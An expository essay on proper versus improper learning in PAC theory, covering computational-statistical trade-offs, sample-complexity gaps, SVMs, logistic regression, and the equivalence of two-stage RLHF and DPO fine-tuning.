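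For 3-term DNF, the curve relating examples to computation is a guess, but researchers have proved a trade-off between the two for some artificial problems. In one by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the labels depend on a secret string of n bits, and the examples include a scrambled version of it. With about 1/ε² examples, a learner can find the secret by trying all 2^n possibilities. Each useful example also reveals whether some subset of the secret's bits has an odd or even sum. With about n/ε² examples, a learner can work out most new labels by combining old ones without finding the secret, which produces an improper predictor. If the scrambling is hard to reverse, a standard assumption in cryptography, no polynomial-time learner succeeds with only about log n examples. Unlike earlier constructions, which needed a realizable problem, this one also works when the problem is misspecified.

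In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) obtained a trade-off from the weaker assumption that RP ≠ NP. They used SAT, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that make a given formula true. Each function in their class corresponds to one formula and takes a formula and a position as input. If the input formula matches the function's own, the function returns the bit at that position in an encoded version of the formula's solution. Otherwise it returns 0.

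This class has VC dimension 1. A single example labelled 1 identifies the puzzle, and a learner with unlimited time can then solve it and predict every other label. A fast learner can instead collect about n examples and read most of the encoded solution from their labels.

A fast learner that needed far fewer examples could solve SAT. If it needs only m examples, one can take a SAT puzzle, choose m random positions, and run the learner on each of the 2^m possible labellings of them. One of the labellings is correct, and from it the learner will probably produce a hypothesis that gets nearly all of the encoded solution right. The encoding tolerates a few wrong bits, so one can recover the solution and check it. If m is about log n, then 2^m is polynomial in n and the whole procedure is fast. Blanc and colleagues conclude that if RP ≠ NP, no polynomial-time learner can learn from only about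 log n examples. Under the stronger assumption that SAT takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, a learner that uses fewer than some fixed fraction of n examples also takes exponential time. These limits apply to improper learners too.

Neither problem would come up in practice. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (2013) studies a more natural one. A halfspace labels points by which side of a flat boundary they are on, and the points here have at most three nonzero coordinates. Without a limit on computing time, about n/ε² examples would be enough, while the paper's efficient algorithm uses about n²/ε². Daniely and colleagues cite this as a case where extra data speeds up computation, assuming that certain random SAT formulas are hard to tell apart from satisfiable ones.

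### When leaving the class does not help either

The elimination algorithm is fast on a class that is hard to learn properly, so a class that is hard to learn properly is not necessarily hard to learn improperly. There is separate evidence that some classes are hard for every learner, and until 2014 nearly all of it came from cryptography, through an argument by Kearns and Valiant. In a public-key code, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can produce as many examples of correct decryption as she likes by encrypting her own messages. If she could learn the decryption function from them, in any form, she would have broken the code. So if the code is secure, a class that contains such decryption functions is hard to learn.

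Ordinary reductions from NP-hard problems do not give results like this. They rely on samples that no member of the class fits, but Daniely and colleagues note that an improper learner may still fit them, as the elimination algorithm did with the second graph. Their solution is to use samples too random for any efficient learner to fit.

Suppose a learner draws 100 examples of 31 bits each from a sample of 40,000 and uses 900 random bits. Those 4,000 bits determine its output, so it has at most 2^4,000 possible hypotheses. If the labels in the larger sample come from coin flips, the probability that a given hypothesis has an error of 25% or less on that sample is at most 2^(−5,000). By the union bound, the probability that any of the learner's possible hypotheses has an error that low is at most 2^(−1,000), whether or not the hypotheses belong to the class. If the learner achieves a small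 error on a sample, the sample is therefore almost certainly not random. An efficient learner could thus distinguish samples that some member of the class fits from random ones, so learning is hard if distinguishing them is hard.

Daniely and colleagues based the hardness of this task on random constraint problems. An example is K-SAT, a form of SAT whose formulas are an "and" of clauses with K literals each. A formula with enough random clauses is almost certainly impossible to satisfy, but no known efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish such formulas from satisfiable ones unless the number of clauses is large. The paper extends this assumption to other kinds of constraint and to many more constraints per variable. Under the extended assumption, no efficient algorithm, proper or improper, can learn

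- DNF formulas whose number of terms grows with n, however slowly;
- intersections of a growing number of halfspaces;
- finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time.

The clause method learns DNF formulas with any fixed number of terms in polynomial time, so the DNF result would locate the boundary precisely.

The extended assumption turned out to be false. Servedio's survey reports that Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer soon found an efficient algorithm for its constraint problem. The proof method still works with other assumptions. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014) uses only an assumption about random K-SAT and shows that DNF is hard to learn when the number of terms grows faster than log n. In 2021 Daniely and Vardi recovered the result for any growing number of terms, using an assumption about pseudorandom generators (functions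 that stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random). *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) lists both assumptions, along with a newer one about noisy sums of a few bits, as reasons to believe that DNF is hard to learn. None of the three assumptions follows from RP ≠ NP.

In 2008 Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that the usual kinds of reduction cannot prove that improper learning is hard by starting from NP-hardness, unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is wrong. The 2025 result based on SAT avoids this barrier because it only concerns learners with a limited number of examples. With enough examples, a learner can learn the class used in that result quickly.

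Misspecification can also make an easy class hard to learn. If some halfspace fits the data perfectly, a learner can find one by linear programming. But Daniely proved in 2016, under another assumption about random constraints, that if the best halfspace gets even a small fixed fraction of labels wrong, no polynomial-time learner, proper or improper, can guarantee doing noticeably better than guessing.

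### Decision trees

A decision tree checks one variable at a time and follows the branch that matches its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. Its size s is the number of leaves. One practical reason to require a tree as the answer is that it labels instances quickly. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) points out that a tree of depth d labels an instance in about d steps, while a polynomial of degree d in n variables, another common kind of hypothesis, can take about n^d.

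*Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) distinguishes strictly proper learners, whose trees must be as small as the target, from weakly proper ones, whose trees may be larger. If the hypothesis class is trees of size at most s, only strictly proper learners are proper in the sense of Bousquet and colleagues. The table gives the best known running times, where "queries" again means labels for points the learner chooses.

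| Output | Data | Distribution | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of size s | Random examples | Any | 2^O(n) |
| Tree that may be larger than s | Random examples | Any | n^O(log s) |
| Tree, for s polynomial in n | Queries | Uniform | n^O(log log n) |
| Any function | Queries | Uniform | Polynomial in n and s |

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler published the n^O(log s) algorithm in 1989. For trees of polynomial size, it takes n^O(log n) time. No faster way to return a tree was known, even with queries and uniformly distributed data, until Blanc, Lange and colleagues reduced the time to n^O(log log n) in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (2021). For n = 1,024, with logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constants in the exponents, this reduces the number of steps from about 10^30 to 10^10. They proved that any tree can be pruned so that every remaining variable is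 influential, meaning that changing its value often changes the label. This leaves far fewer variables to consider at each branch. Their algorithm also works when the problem is misspecified.

An improper learner for the same problem takes polynomial time. It uses queries to find the few parity functions (which indicate whether a chosen set of bits has an odd or even sum) that best match the target, and predicts with a weighted sum of them. *Open Problem* (2022) asks whether a learner that returns a tree can also run in polynomial time. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) still gives the running time for proper learning as n^O(log log n), which is more than polynomial.

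The known lower bounds don't settle the question because they apply only to learners that must handle every distribution. Koch, Strassle and Tan proved two of them in 2023, according to Servedio's survey. The first rules out running times of roughly n^(log log s) for any learner that returns a DNF formula, assuming that SAT takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms. It also covers learners that return trees, since a tree is easy to rewrite as a DNF formula. The second rules out polynomial-time proper learning even with queries, under a similar assumption. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) describes the 2023 bounds as applying to the uniform distribution, but the survey correctly places the first among results for arbitrary distributions. The 2024 paper on inapproximability showed that the problem stays hard with queries even if the learner's tree may be larger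 than the target by any constant factor.

Recent algorithms have weakened the assumptions about the data without improving the running time. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) combines the 2021 algorithm with a test that checks whether the data look uniform enough for the learner's guarantee to hold. The combination returns a tree but takes (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)) time, which is again about n^(log n) for trees of polynomial size.

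The advantage of improper learning for trees also depends on the queries. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* cites a lower bound of n^Ω(log n) for algorithms that have only random examples from the uniform distribution and use them only to estimate averages. The bound applies whatever form the hypothesis takes, so these algorithms are slow even when they are allowed to return something other than a tree.

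## Why an answer outside the class can need fewer examples

The elimination algorithm saves time by outputting a hypothesis outside the class, but it needs more examples as a result. In some problems, allowing hypotheses outside the class also reduces the number of examples needed, which helps even a learner with unlimited computing time.

### One missing point among 100

Suppose there are 100 possible instances, and each hypothesis in the class labels exactly one of them 0 and the rest 1. The class has VC dimension 1, because no hypothesis labels two instances 0. The learner must reach an error of at most ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

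An improper learner can return the rule "label everything 1", which is outside the class, until it sees a 0. A single 0 identifies the target. The learner therefore fails only if the target's missing point has probability above 0.01 and never appears in the sample. Under any distribution, the chance of that in n draws is less than 0.99^n, which drops below 0.05 at n = 299.

A proper learner has to name a missing point. Suppose the true missing point has probability 0 and the other 99 points are equally likely. Every label is then a 1, so the learner can only rule out points it has seen. Naming a wrong point gives an error of 1/99, just above 0.01, so the learner must name the right one. If u of the 99 points are still unseen, u + 1 candidates remain. When the target is chosen at random, any guess among them is right with probability 1/(u + 1).

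After n draws, the expected number of unseen points is λ = 99(98/99)^n. The actual number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of a correct guess is about (1 − e^(−λ))/λ. This reaches 95% when λ is about 0.10, which takes roughly 680 draws. A proper learner therefore needs about 2.3 times as many draws here as an improper one. The finite-class bound shows that 761 draws are enough for any learner that names a point consistent with its data.

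The proper learner's task is the coupon collector's problem, in which a collector draws coupons at random until every kind has appeared. *Quantum Coupon Collector* (Arunachalam, Belovs and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard calculation. A collector who has i of the k kinds needs k/(k − i) draws on average to get a new one, and these waits add up to about k ln k. For 99 points the average is 513 draws, 99 of which are spent waiting for the last point. The proper learner needs more than 513 because it must succeed 95% of the time.

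Nayak and Sinha (2024) describe the general version, which they call folklore, in *Proper versus Improper Quantum PAC Learning*. With about 1/ε points, improper learning takes on the order of 1/ε examples and proper learning takes on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/ε). The gap widens slowly as ε shrinks. With a million points and an error of one in a million, the proper learner needs about 5.4 times as many examples as the improper learner at the same confidence.

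### Majority votes

For binary labels, requiring a learner to be proper increases the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor. Any learner that returns a member of the class with no training errors needs at most on the order of (d/ε) ln(1/ε) + (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples, where d is the VC dimension. Every learner, proper or not, needs at least on the order of d/ε + (1/ε) ln(1/δ). For decades nobody knew whether any algorithm could match this lower bound for every class. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, found one that does, building on a slightly weaker result by Simon. It takes a majority vote of classifiers trained on different parts of the data.

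A much simpler method than Hanneke's splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains a classifier with no training errors on each, and takes a majority vote. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that this also reaches the optimal order, as earlier researchers had conjectured. If the vote is wrong at some point, at least two of the three classifiers are wrong there. A single classifier's error may include the extra logarithmic factor, but the probability that two independently trained classifiers are both wrong at the same point is of order d/n.

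In the 100-point class, 300 draws give three blocks of 100, and each block misses about 36 of the 99 ordinary points. Suppose each block's classifier picks one of its unseen points at random and labels it 0. Each classifier has almost certainly picked the wrong point, but the three usually pick different points, so every point gets at least two votes for 1 and the result is "label everything 1". The vote fails only if two classifiers pick the same wrong point, which happens less than 3% of the time. Voting among members of the class thus produces the useful answer outside it, without anyone having designed that answer.

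The theorem gives an order of growth, and the constant in its bound is 10 million. For a class of VC dimension 1 at 95% confidence, the bound guarantees an error below 100% only after about 40 million examples. The calculation for the 100-point class suggests that the constant is this large more because of the proof than because of the method.

### The dual Helly number

Only some classes force the extra logarithm on every proper learner. Bousquet and colleagues traced the difference between classes to how easily one can show that no member of the class fits a set of labelled points.

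The dual Helly number of a class is the smallest k such that every set of labelled points that no member fits has a subset of at most k points that no member fits. For cutoff rules, two points are enough. If no cutoff fits a set of test results, the set must contain a lower result labelled ill and a higher one labelled healthy, and no cutoff fits both. The 100-point class needs all 100 points. No member fits the labelling with a 1 on every point, but after removing any one point, some member fits the other 99.

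| Class | Dual Helly number | A conflict of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rules | 2 | A lower result ill, a higher one healthy |
| Intervals | 3 | Ill, healthy, ill in ascending order |
| Straight lines in the plane | 4 | Three corners of a triangle ill, a point inside it healthy |
| All but one of 100 points | 100 | Every point labelled 1 |

(The values assume a finite set of instances, and the first three classes include the rules that label everything alike. Bousquet and colleagues use two variants of the number to deal with infinite sets.)

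When k is small, a proper learner can imitate a majority vote. In the plane, where k = 4, the learner trains five lines. Some single line must agree with the majority on every point where at most one of the five disagrees with it. If none did, four of those points, with their majority labels, would form a conflict. But at most one line disagrees with the majority on each of the four points, so at least one of the five lines agrees with it on all four, and they can't form a conflict. The learner therefore returns a line that agrees with the majority on every point where at most one of the five disagrees. This line can be wrong only where at least two of the five are wrong, just as a majority of three is wrong only where at least two of the three are wrong.

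In general the method uses k + 1 voters. The line it returns may misclassify some training examples, which is odd for an optimal learner in a realizable problem. Bousquet and colleagues show that the method needs on the order of (k²/ε)(d ln k + ln(1/δ)) examples, with no ln(1/ε). They also use the coupon-collector argument to prove that every proper learner needs at least on the order of (1/ε) ln k examples once ε is at most 1/k. If conflicts of unlimited size exist, proper learners cannot avoid the extra ln(1/ε).

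A factor of k² is much larger than ln k. For the 100-point class, the upper bound is far larger than the 761 examples that the finite-class bound already guarantees are enough. The dual Helly number determines whether the factor by which proper learning increases the number of examples needed stays bounded as ε shrinks, but it gives much less information about how large that factor is.

It also doesn't quite settle the question for every infinite class. Suppose the instances are the whole numbers and each hypothesis labels exactly one of them 1. If many different hypotheses vote, at most one labels any given number 1, so a large majority labels every number 0. No hypothesis in the class does that, so the voting method fails. But Bousquet and colleagues found a proper learner that avoids the logarithm. If the sample includes a number labelled 1, the learner picks the hypothesis that labels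 that number 1. Otherwise it picks the hypothesis for the number just above the largest in the sample. The numbers above the largest one seen can have little total probability, because otherwise the sample would probably have included one of them. This approach doesn't carry over to the 100-point class, which has no spare point at the end.

### Support vector machines

The class of halfspaces in n dimensions has a dual Helly number of n + 2, so some proper learner must have the optimal dependence on ε. The support vector machine (SVM), a standard algorithm, is fully optimal. It is also proper for this class, because it returns the halfspace whose flat boundary separates the two labels with the widest possible gap on each side.

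At most n + 1 of the training points determine this boundary, and deleting any other point leaves it unchanged. Suppose we train an SVM on m points and test it on one more. All m + 1 points come from the same distribution, so we can treat the test point as a random pick from the full set. If it isn't one of the at most n + 1 points that determine the full set's boundary, leaving it out of training doesn't change that boundary, and the SVM classifies it correctly. The expected error is therefore at most (n + 1)/(m + 1), with no logarithm.

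Vapnik and Chervonenkis knew this in the 1960s. In 1974 they asked whether the same rate holds with high probability, and the question stayed open until Bousquet and colleagues proved that it does. Their bound follows from a counting argument, which is easiest to follow in the plane, where three points determine the boundary. If a sample of m examples is divided into six equal blocks, some three blocks contain all the determining points. An SVM trained on those three blocks alone gives the same boundary, which makes no mistakes on the other half of the sample. For any one choice of three blocks, a boundary with error above ε would make no mistakes on the other half with probability at most e^(−εm/2). There are 20 ways to choose the blocks, so by the union bound the SVM's error exceeds ε with probability at most 20e^(−εm/2). Under the paper's slightly looser version of this bound, 357 examples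 are enough for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence.

Here a proper learner needs at most a constant factor more examples than an improper one, and the same is true of several other classes, such as intervals. For intervals, the learner returns the smallest interval that contains every ill result, which is in the class because the overlap of two intervals is either an interval or empty.

### Classes that no proper learner can learn

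With more than two labels, there is no longer a logarithmic limit on how many extra examples a proper learner can need. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) proved this in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, using labels that reveal the whole target. With 1,000 points, for example, each hypothesis picks 500 and gives them all the same label, which is a complete list of those 500. It gives the other points a blank label.

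An improper learner can predict blank everywhere until it sees a list, which identifies the target. As in the first example, 299 draws are enough for an error of 1% with 95% confidence, however many points there are. A proper learner must choose 500 points to label with a list. Suppose the target's own 500 points have probability 0 and the rest are equally likely, so that every label the learner sees is blank. After it has seen 100 different points, 900 remain, of which 400 are outside the target's list. If it picks 500 of the 900, about 222 will be wrong, an error of 44%. To bring the average error down to 1%, it must see all but about five of the 500 outside points, which takes about 2,300 draws. Doubling the number of points doubles the number of draws needed. With infinitely many points and labels, a version of this class is learnable, but no proper learner can learn it from any number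 of examples.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that, for multiclass problems in general, an optimal learner must be improper. The learner they analyse, the one-inclusion algorithm, predicts the label of one new point at a time. It lists every way that members of the class could label the training points and the new point together, and groups the labellings that differ at only one point. It then chooses one labelling from each group, arranging the choices so that no labelling is passed over in too many groups. The known training labels identify one group, and the labelling chosen from that group gives the prediction for the new point. Because the algorithm handles each new point separately, its predictions taken together may match no member of the class.

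The same unlimited gap can occur in binary problems if the definition of error is stricter. In adversarially robust learning, an opponent may slightly alter each instance before it reaches the classifier, which must label every permitted alteration correctly. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) built a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly.

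Suppose there are 300 images, all correctly labelled 1. Each hypothesis in the class has 100 weak images. It labels one altered version of each weak image 0 and everything else 1, and no two hypotheses mislabel the same altered version. Suppose also that the data come only from the 200 images on which the target hypothesis is robust. After 100 examples, a proper learner has seen at most half of those 200, and it must return a hypothesis with 100 weak images. Even if it avoids every image it has seen, at least half of the remaining images are among the 200, and it can't tell which. Its robust error therefore averages at least 25%. Labelling everything 1, which is outside the class, gives no robust error. The full class combines such collections of every size, so no fixed number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

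Montasser's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), also shows that for any class of finite VC dimension and any set of permitted alterations, some improper learner succeeds, although it may need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. In practice, people usually pick a class and minimise the robust training error over it, which is proper learning. The negative result for proper learners rules out a general guarantee for this approach, but it doesn't show that the approach fails on ordinary image data, since the class used in the proof is artificial.

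Every hypothesis in these classes has a flaw somewhere, and the target's flaw is harmless only because no data fall there. A proper learner must choose a hypothesis with a flaw, without knowing where a flaw would be harmless.

### Mixing two wrong predictors

So far, some member of the class has been exactly right. When none is, a mixture of members can predict better than any single member. In the simplest case, the class has two members, "always predict +1" and "always predict −1". A coin comes up +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

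Predicting +1 gives a loss of 0 or 4, so its expected loss is 4(1 − p), and the expected loss of predicting −1 is 4p. Predicting 0 always gives a loss of 1. If p = 0.55, the expected losses for +1, −1 and 0 are 1.8, 2.2 and 1. Predicting 0 has a lower expected loss than both members of the class whenever p is between 1/4 and 3/4, and a learner can choose it without any data.

A proper learner must work out which way the coin leans. This is hard when the lean is about the same size as the random variation in the sample, with p = 1/2 + 1/(2√n). For n = 100, that is the 55% coin. A learner that follows the majority of 100 tosses chooses wrongly about 16% of the time, and the wrong choice has an expected loss 0.4 higher than the right one, so the average excess loss over the better member is about 0.063. With 10,000 tosses, the hard case is p = 0.505. The learner is still wrong about 16% of the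 time, but each mistake adds only 0.04, so the excess is about 0.0063. A hundred times the data reduces the excess tenfold, which is the 1/√n rate. No other proper learner can do better on both this coin and the one with the opposite lean, because following the majority is the best way to tell them apart.

Always predicting 0 is a poor rule if the coin nearly always lands on +1. A learner that mixes the two members can handle both cases. It starts with equal weights, multiplies each member's weight by e^(−loss/8) after every toss, and predicts the weighted average. The function e^(−loss/8) is concave in the prediction over the relevant range, so the factor for the average prediction is at least the weighted average of the two members' factors. Multiplying these factors over n tosses shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds the better member's by at most 8 ln 2, or about 5.5. The excess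 per toss is therefore at most about 5.5/n. For 10,000 tosses this is 0.00055, less than a tenth of the proper learner's excess. On a nearly fair coin, the mixture usually does better than either member.

### Logistic regression

The same trick improves logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a label from a weighted sum of d features. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. Suppose the weight vector has length at most B and the feature vector has length at most R. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019) lists two kinds of guarantee for proper learners, one with excess loss of order BR/√n and the other with excess loss of order d·e^(BR)/n.

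The second bound shrinks faster with n, but it includes a factor that grows exponentially with BR. With d = 10, BR = 10 and a million examples, the first bound is 0.01 and the second is 0.22, ignoring other constants and logarithms. The second becomes smaller only after about 485 million examples. Hazan and colleagues proved in 2014 that proper learners can't achieve the faster rate without this exponential dependence.

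Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, got around the lower bound with an improper learner. For this loss, e^(−loss) is the probability given to the correct label. The factor for a mixture of forecasts therefore exactly equals the average of its members' factors, and the argument used for the coin works without the 8. The mixture is improper because an average of logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. The dependence on B falls from exponential to logarithmic, which the paper calls a doubly exponential improvement, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

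The later algorithm in *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) leaves the class in a different way, by refitting its weights for each new instance. Before predicting, it adds the instance to its past data twice, once with each possible label, and fits a single weight vector to everything. If the earlier fit would have made a confident wrong prediction, the copy with the correct label makes that prediction less confident. The copy with the wrong label has little effect, because the earlier fit already matched it well. Each prediction comes from an ordinary logistic model, but the weights change with the instance, so the rule as a whole is outside the class.

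These gains depend on the model being misspecified, meaning that no logistic model generated the data. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023) points out that the 2014 lower bound relies on misspecification, and that the length of the weight vector has a very different effect when a logistic model did generate the data and the aim is to estimate its weights. An improper method may not estimate those weights, which matters to a researcher who wants to interpret them. Misspecification is also relevant to fitting a reward model to preference data, since this is a form of logistic regression.

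### When the examples come in a different form

In the 100-point example, the proper learner mostly drew points it had already seen. A learner that can choose which points to query never repeats one, and can find the missing point with at most 99 queries. This fits Wang and Dughmi's result that improper output brings essentially no advantage when a learner can query any label.

Their method for turning an improper learner into a proper one needs few questions only if the error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. If the error after n questions shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, getting all m sample points right takes about m questions. Since m is of order (d/ε) ln(1/ε), the number of questions again includes the logarithmic factor. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a logarithmic advantage for improper learners in classes where the error doesn't shrink exponentially.

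The form of the data can also remove a gap. Arunachalam and colleagues studied quantum examples, in which each copy of a quantum state contains all the points with nonzero probability at once. If only one of n points is missing, a proper learner can identify it from on the order of n copies, without the extra logarithmic factor. Nayak and Sinha then restored the gap by attaching irrelevant data to each point. Ordinary learners can ignore this data, but it stops the quantum method from working.

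At the other extreme, a medical database may list confirmed cases of an illness and nobody who is healthy. The learner sees only positive examples, but its error is measured on everyone. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that three points are then enough for an unlimited gap. Suppose the points are 0, 1 and 2, and the class contains two hypotheses, one positive on 0 and 1 and the other positive on 0 and 2. If every example is a 0, the population might be split evenly between 0 and 1 with the second hypothesis true, or between 0 and 2 with the first one true. The learner can't distinguish these cases, and in each the wrong hypothesis has an error of 50%. A proper learner must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them, however many examples it has. An improper learner can label only 0 as positive, which is correct in both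 cases.

The general improper method for learning from positive examples labels a point positive only if every hypothesis consistent with the sample does. For intervals, a proper learner can also do this, because the result is the smallest interval containing the examples. In 1987 Natarajan conjectured that proper learning from positive examples is possible only when the result of this method always belongs to the class.

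Ben-David and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a class of sets of whole numbers. It contains {1}, {2}, and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. If the sample contains many 1s and 2s and nothing else, the cautious answer is {1, 2}, which is not in the class. But a learner can return {1, 2, i} with i picked at random from 1,000 possibilities. It then wrongly includes any particular number with probability at most 1/1,000, so the expected error from false positives is at most 0.1%. With the three-point class, the learner has only two hypotheses to pick from, so it includes one of the wrong points at least half the time.

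Their full answer is that a class is properly learnable from positive examples if and only if it has finite VC dimension and, for any limit η, every sample has a list of consistent members in which each point outside the cautious answer belongs to at most a fraction η of the list. The length of the list may depend on η but not on the sample. For some classes that meet this condition, no deterministic proper learner succeeds, so the random choice is necessary.

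## Two ways to fine-tune on preferences, and when they agree

Fine-tuning a language model on preferences also means choosing a function from a class to fit labelled examples. In two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the preferences and then train a policy to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the policy to the preferences in a single stage. Under certain assumptions, the two methods produce the same policy. When those assumptions fail, the better method depends partly on whether the class of reward models or the class of policies is too small.

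### Preferences as differences in reward

Both methods start from the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has an unknown reward r(x, y), and that a judge prefers y1 to y2 with probability

σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The judge prefers A to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731, B to C with the same probability, and A to C with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

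The first stage of RLHF estimates these rewards with an explicit reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score for the whole response. Training minimises the sum, over all pairs in the data, of

−log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)),

where y+ is the response the judge preferred and y− is the other one. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the model scores the preferred response 1 higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if it scores the preferred response 1 lower.

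*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains why this is logistic regression. If the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, the difference between two scores is the same weighted sum of the differences in features. It also points out that preferences reveal only differences in reward. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 would predict exactly the same choices as 2, 1 and 0.

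The Bradley-Terry model can't represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose one judge ranks the responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No rewards can reproduce this cycle, and the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the model is unreasonable for preferences pooled across raters, but they use it in their theorems. The problem also affects DPO, which relies on the same model.

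### From a reward to a policy

A policy that always returned the highest-scoring response would maximise expected reward but have no variety. The simplest version of the second stage therefore maximises expected reward plus entropy. Entropy is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the policy π. Entropy is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy, called the soft-optimal policy, gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward.

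For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the values of e^r are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The objective is then 2.41, compared with 2 for always returning A and 2.10 for choosing at random.

We can recover the original preferences from these probabilities. When the response is either A or B, the policy returns A with probability 0.665/(0.665 + 0.245) = 0.731, which is how often the judge prefers A to B. The same calculation for A and C gives 0.881.

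Swamy and colleagues show that if the policy class doesn't contain the soft-optimal policy, the second stage selects the policy π in the class with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the soft-optimal policy. This divergence is the average, over responses from π, of the log of the ratio of π's probability to the soft-optimal policy's. It equals the amount by which π's objective falls short of the maximum. The shortfall is 0.41 for always returning A and 0.31 for choosing at random.

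In practice, developers usually replace the entropy term with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is typically the model before preference training. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The objective becomes

expected reward − β × (KL divergence of π from π_ref),

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The best policy for this objective is

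π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and β = 1, the best policy gives them 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179.

Z(x) is quick to compute for three responses. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^249 responses of 53 tokens, the maximum length in Swamy and colleagues' main experiments, which is too many to sum over. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, which samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

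### From a policy back to a reward

DPO avoids both the reward model and the sampling by using the formula for the best policy in reverse. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the derivation. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a pair:

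−log σ(β log(π(y+|x)/π_ref(y+|x)) − β log(π(y−|x)/π_ref(y−|x))).

Everything in this expression is a probability that the policy or the reference can compute directly. Training adjusts the policy to reduce the loss, as with any classifier.

The term β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward model. For the policy with probabilities 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179, it assigns rewards of 0.97, −0.03 and −1.03 to A, B and C. These are the original rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each reduced by 1.03. In the version without a reference policy, the implicit reward is the log of the response's probability.

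Online DPO combines the two methods. In Swamy and colleagues' version, the starting policy generates 25 responses to each prompt and an explicit reward model ranks them. DPO then trains on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-ranked responses to each prompt, with the starting policy as the reference. This procedure uses a reward model and fresh samples, as two-stage RLHF does, but trains with the same algorithm as offline DPO. Online and offline DPO therefore differ only in their training data.

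### When the two methods must agree

Swamy and colleagues prove two equivalence theorems. The first covers the version with an entropy term and no reference policy. In that version, two-stage RLHF and direct fitting of the policy give the same answer if the explicit and implicit reward models form the same set of functions and training finds the exact optimum at every stage.

Suppose direct fitting returns the policy with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Its implicit rewards are the logs of these probabilities, −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The first stage of RLHF minimises the same loss over the same set of functions, so it produces the same rewards. The second stage then looks for the policy with probabilities proportional to e^r. Since e^(log π) = π, it returns the same policy as direct fitting.

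This argument doesn't require the class to contain the true reward, and it holds for any number of preference pairs. But real training only approximates the optimum, and the two sets of functions may differ even when the models share an architecture. An explicit reward model scores the whole response at once, while an implicit one adds up log-probabilities token by token.

The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that the best fit is unique. Usually many functions fit equally well, because the loss doesn't depend on responses that appear in no pair. In that case, the theorem shows that the two methods have the same set of best solutions, but training could still lead each method to a different one, just as different algorithms can find different exact fits in linear regression.

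The second theorem adds a reference policy and needs a further assumption. Suppose direct fitting without a reference would return probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the reference probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and β = 1, DPO's best policy is the product of the two, rescaled to sum to 1, or 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179. Two-stage RLHF has the same target. A small policy class might contain the policy fitted without a reference but not the rescaled product, so the theorem assumes that it contains both. Swamy and colleagues call this realizability, though it concerns the best fit to the data, which may differ from the true optimum.

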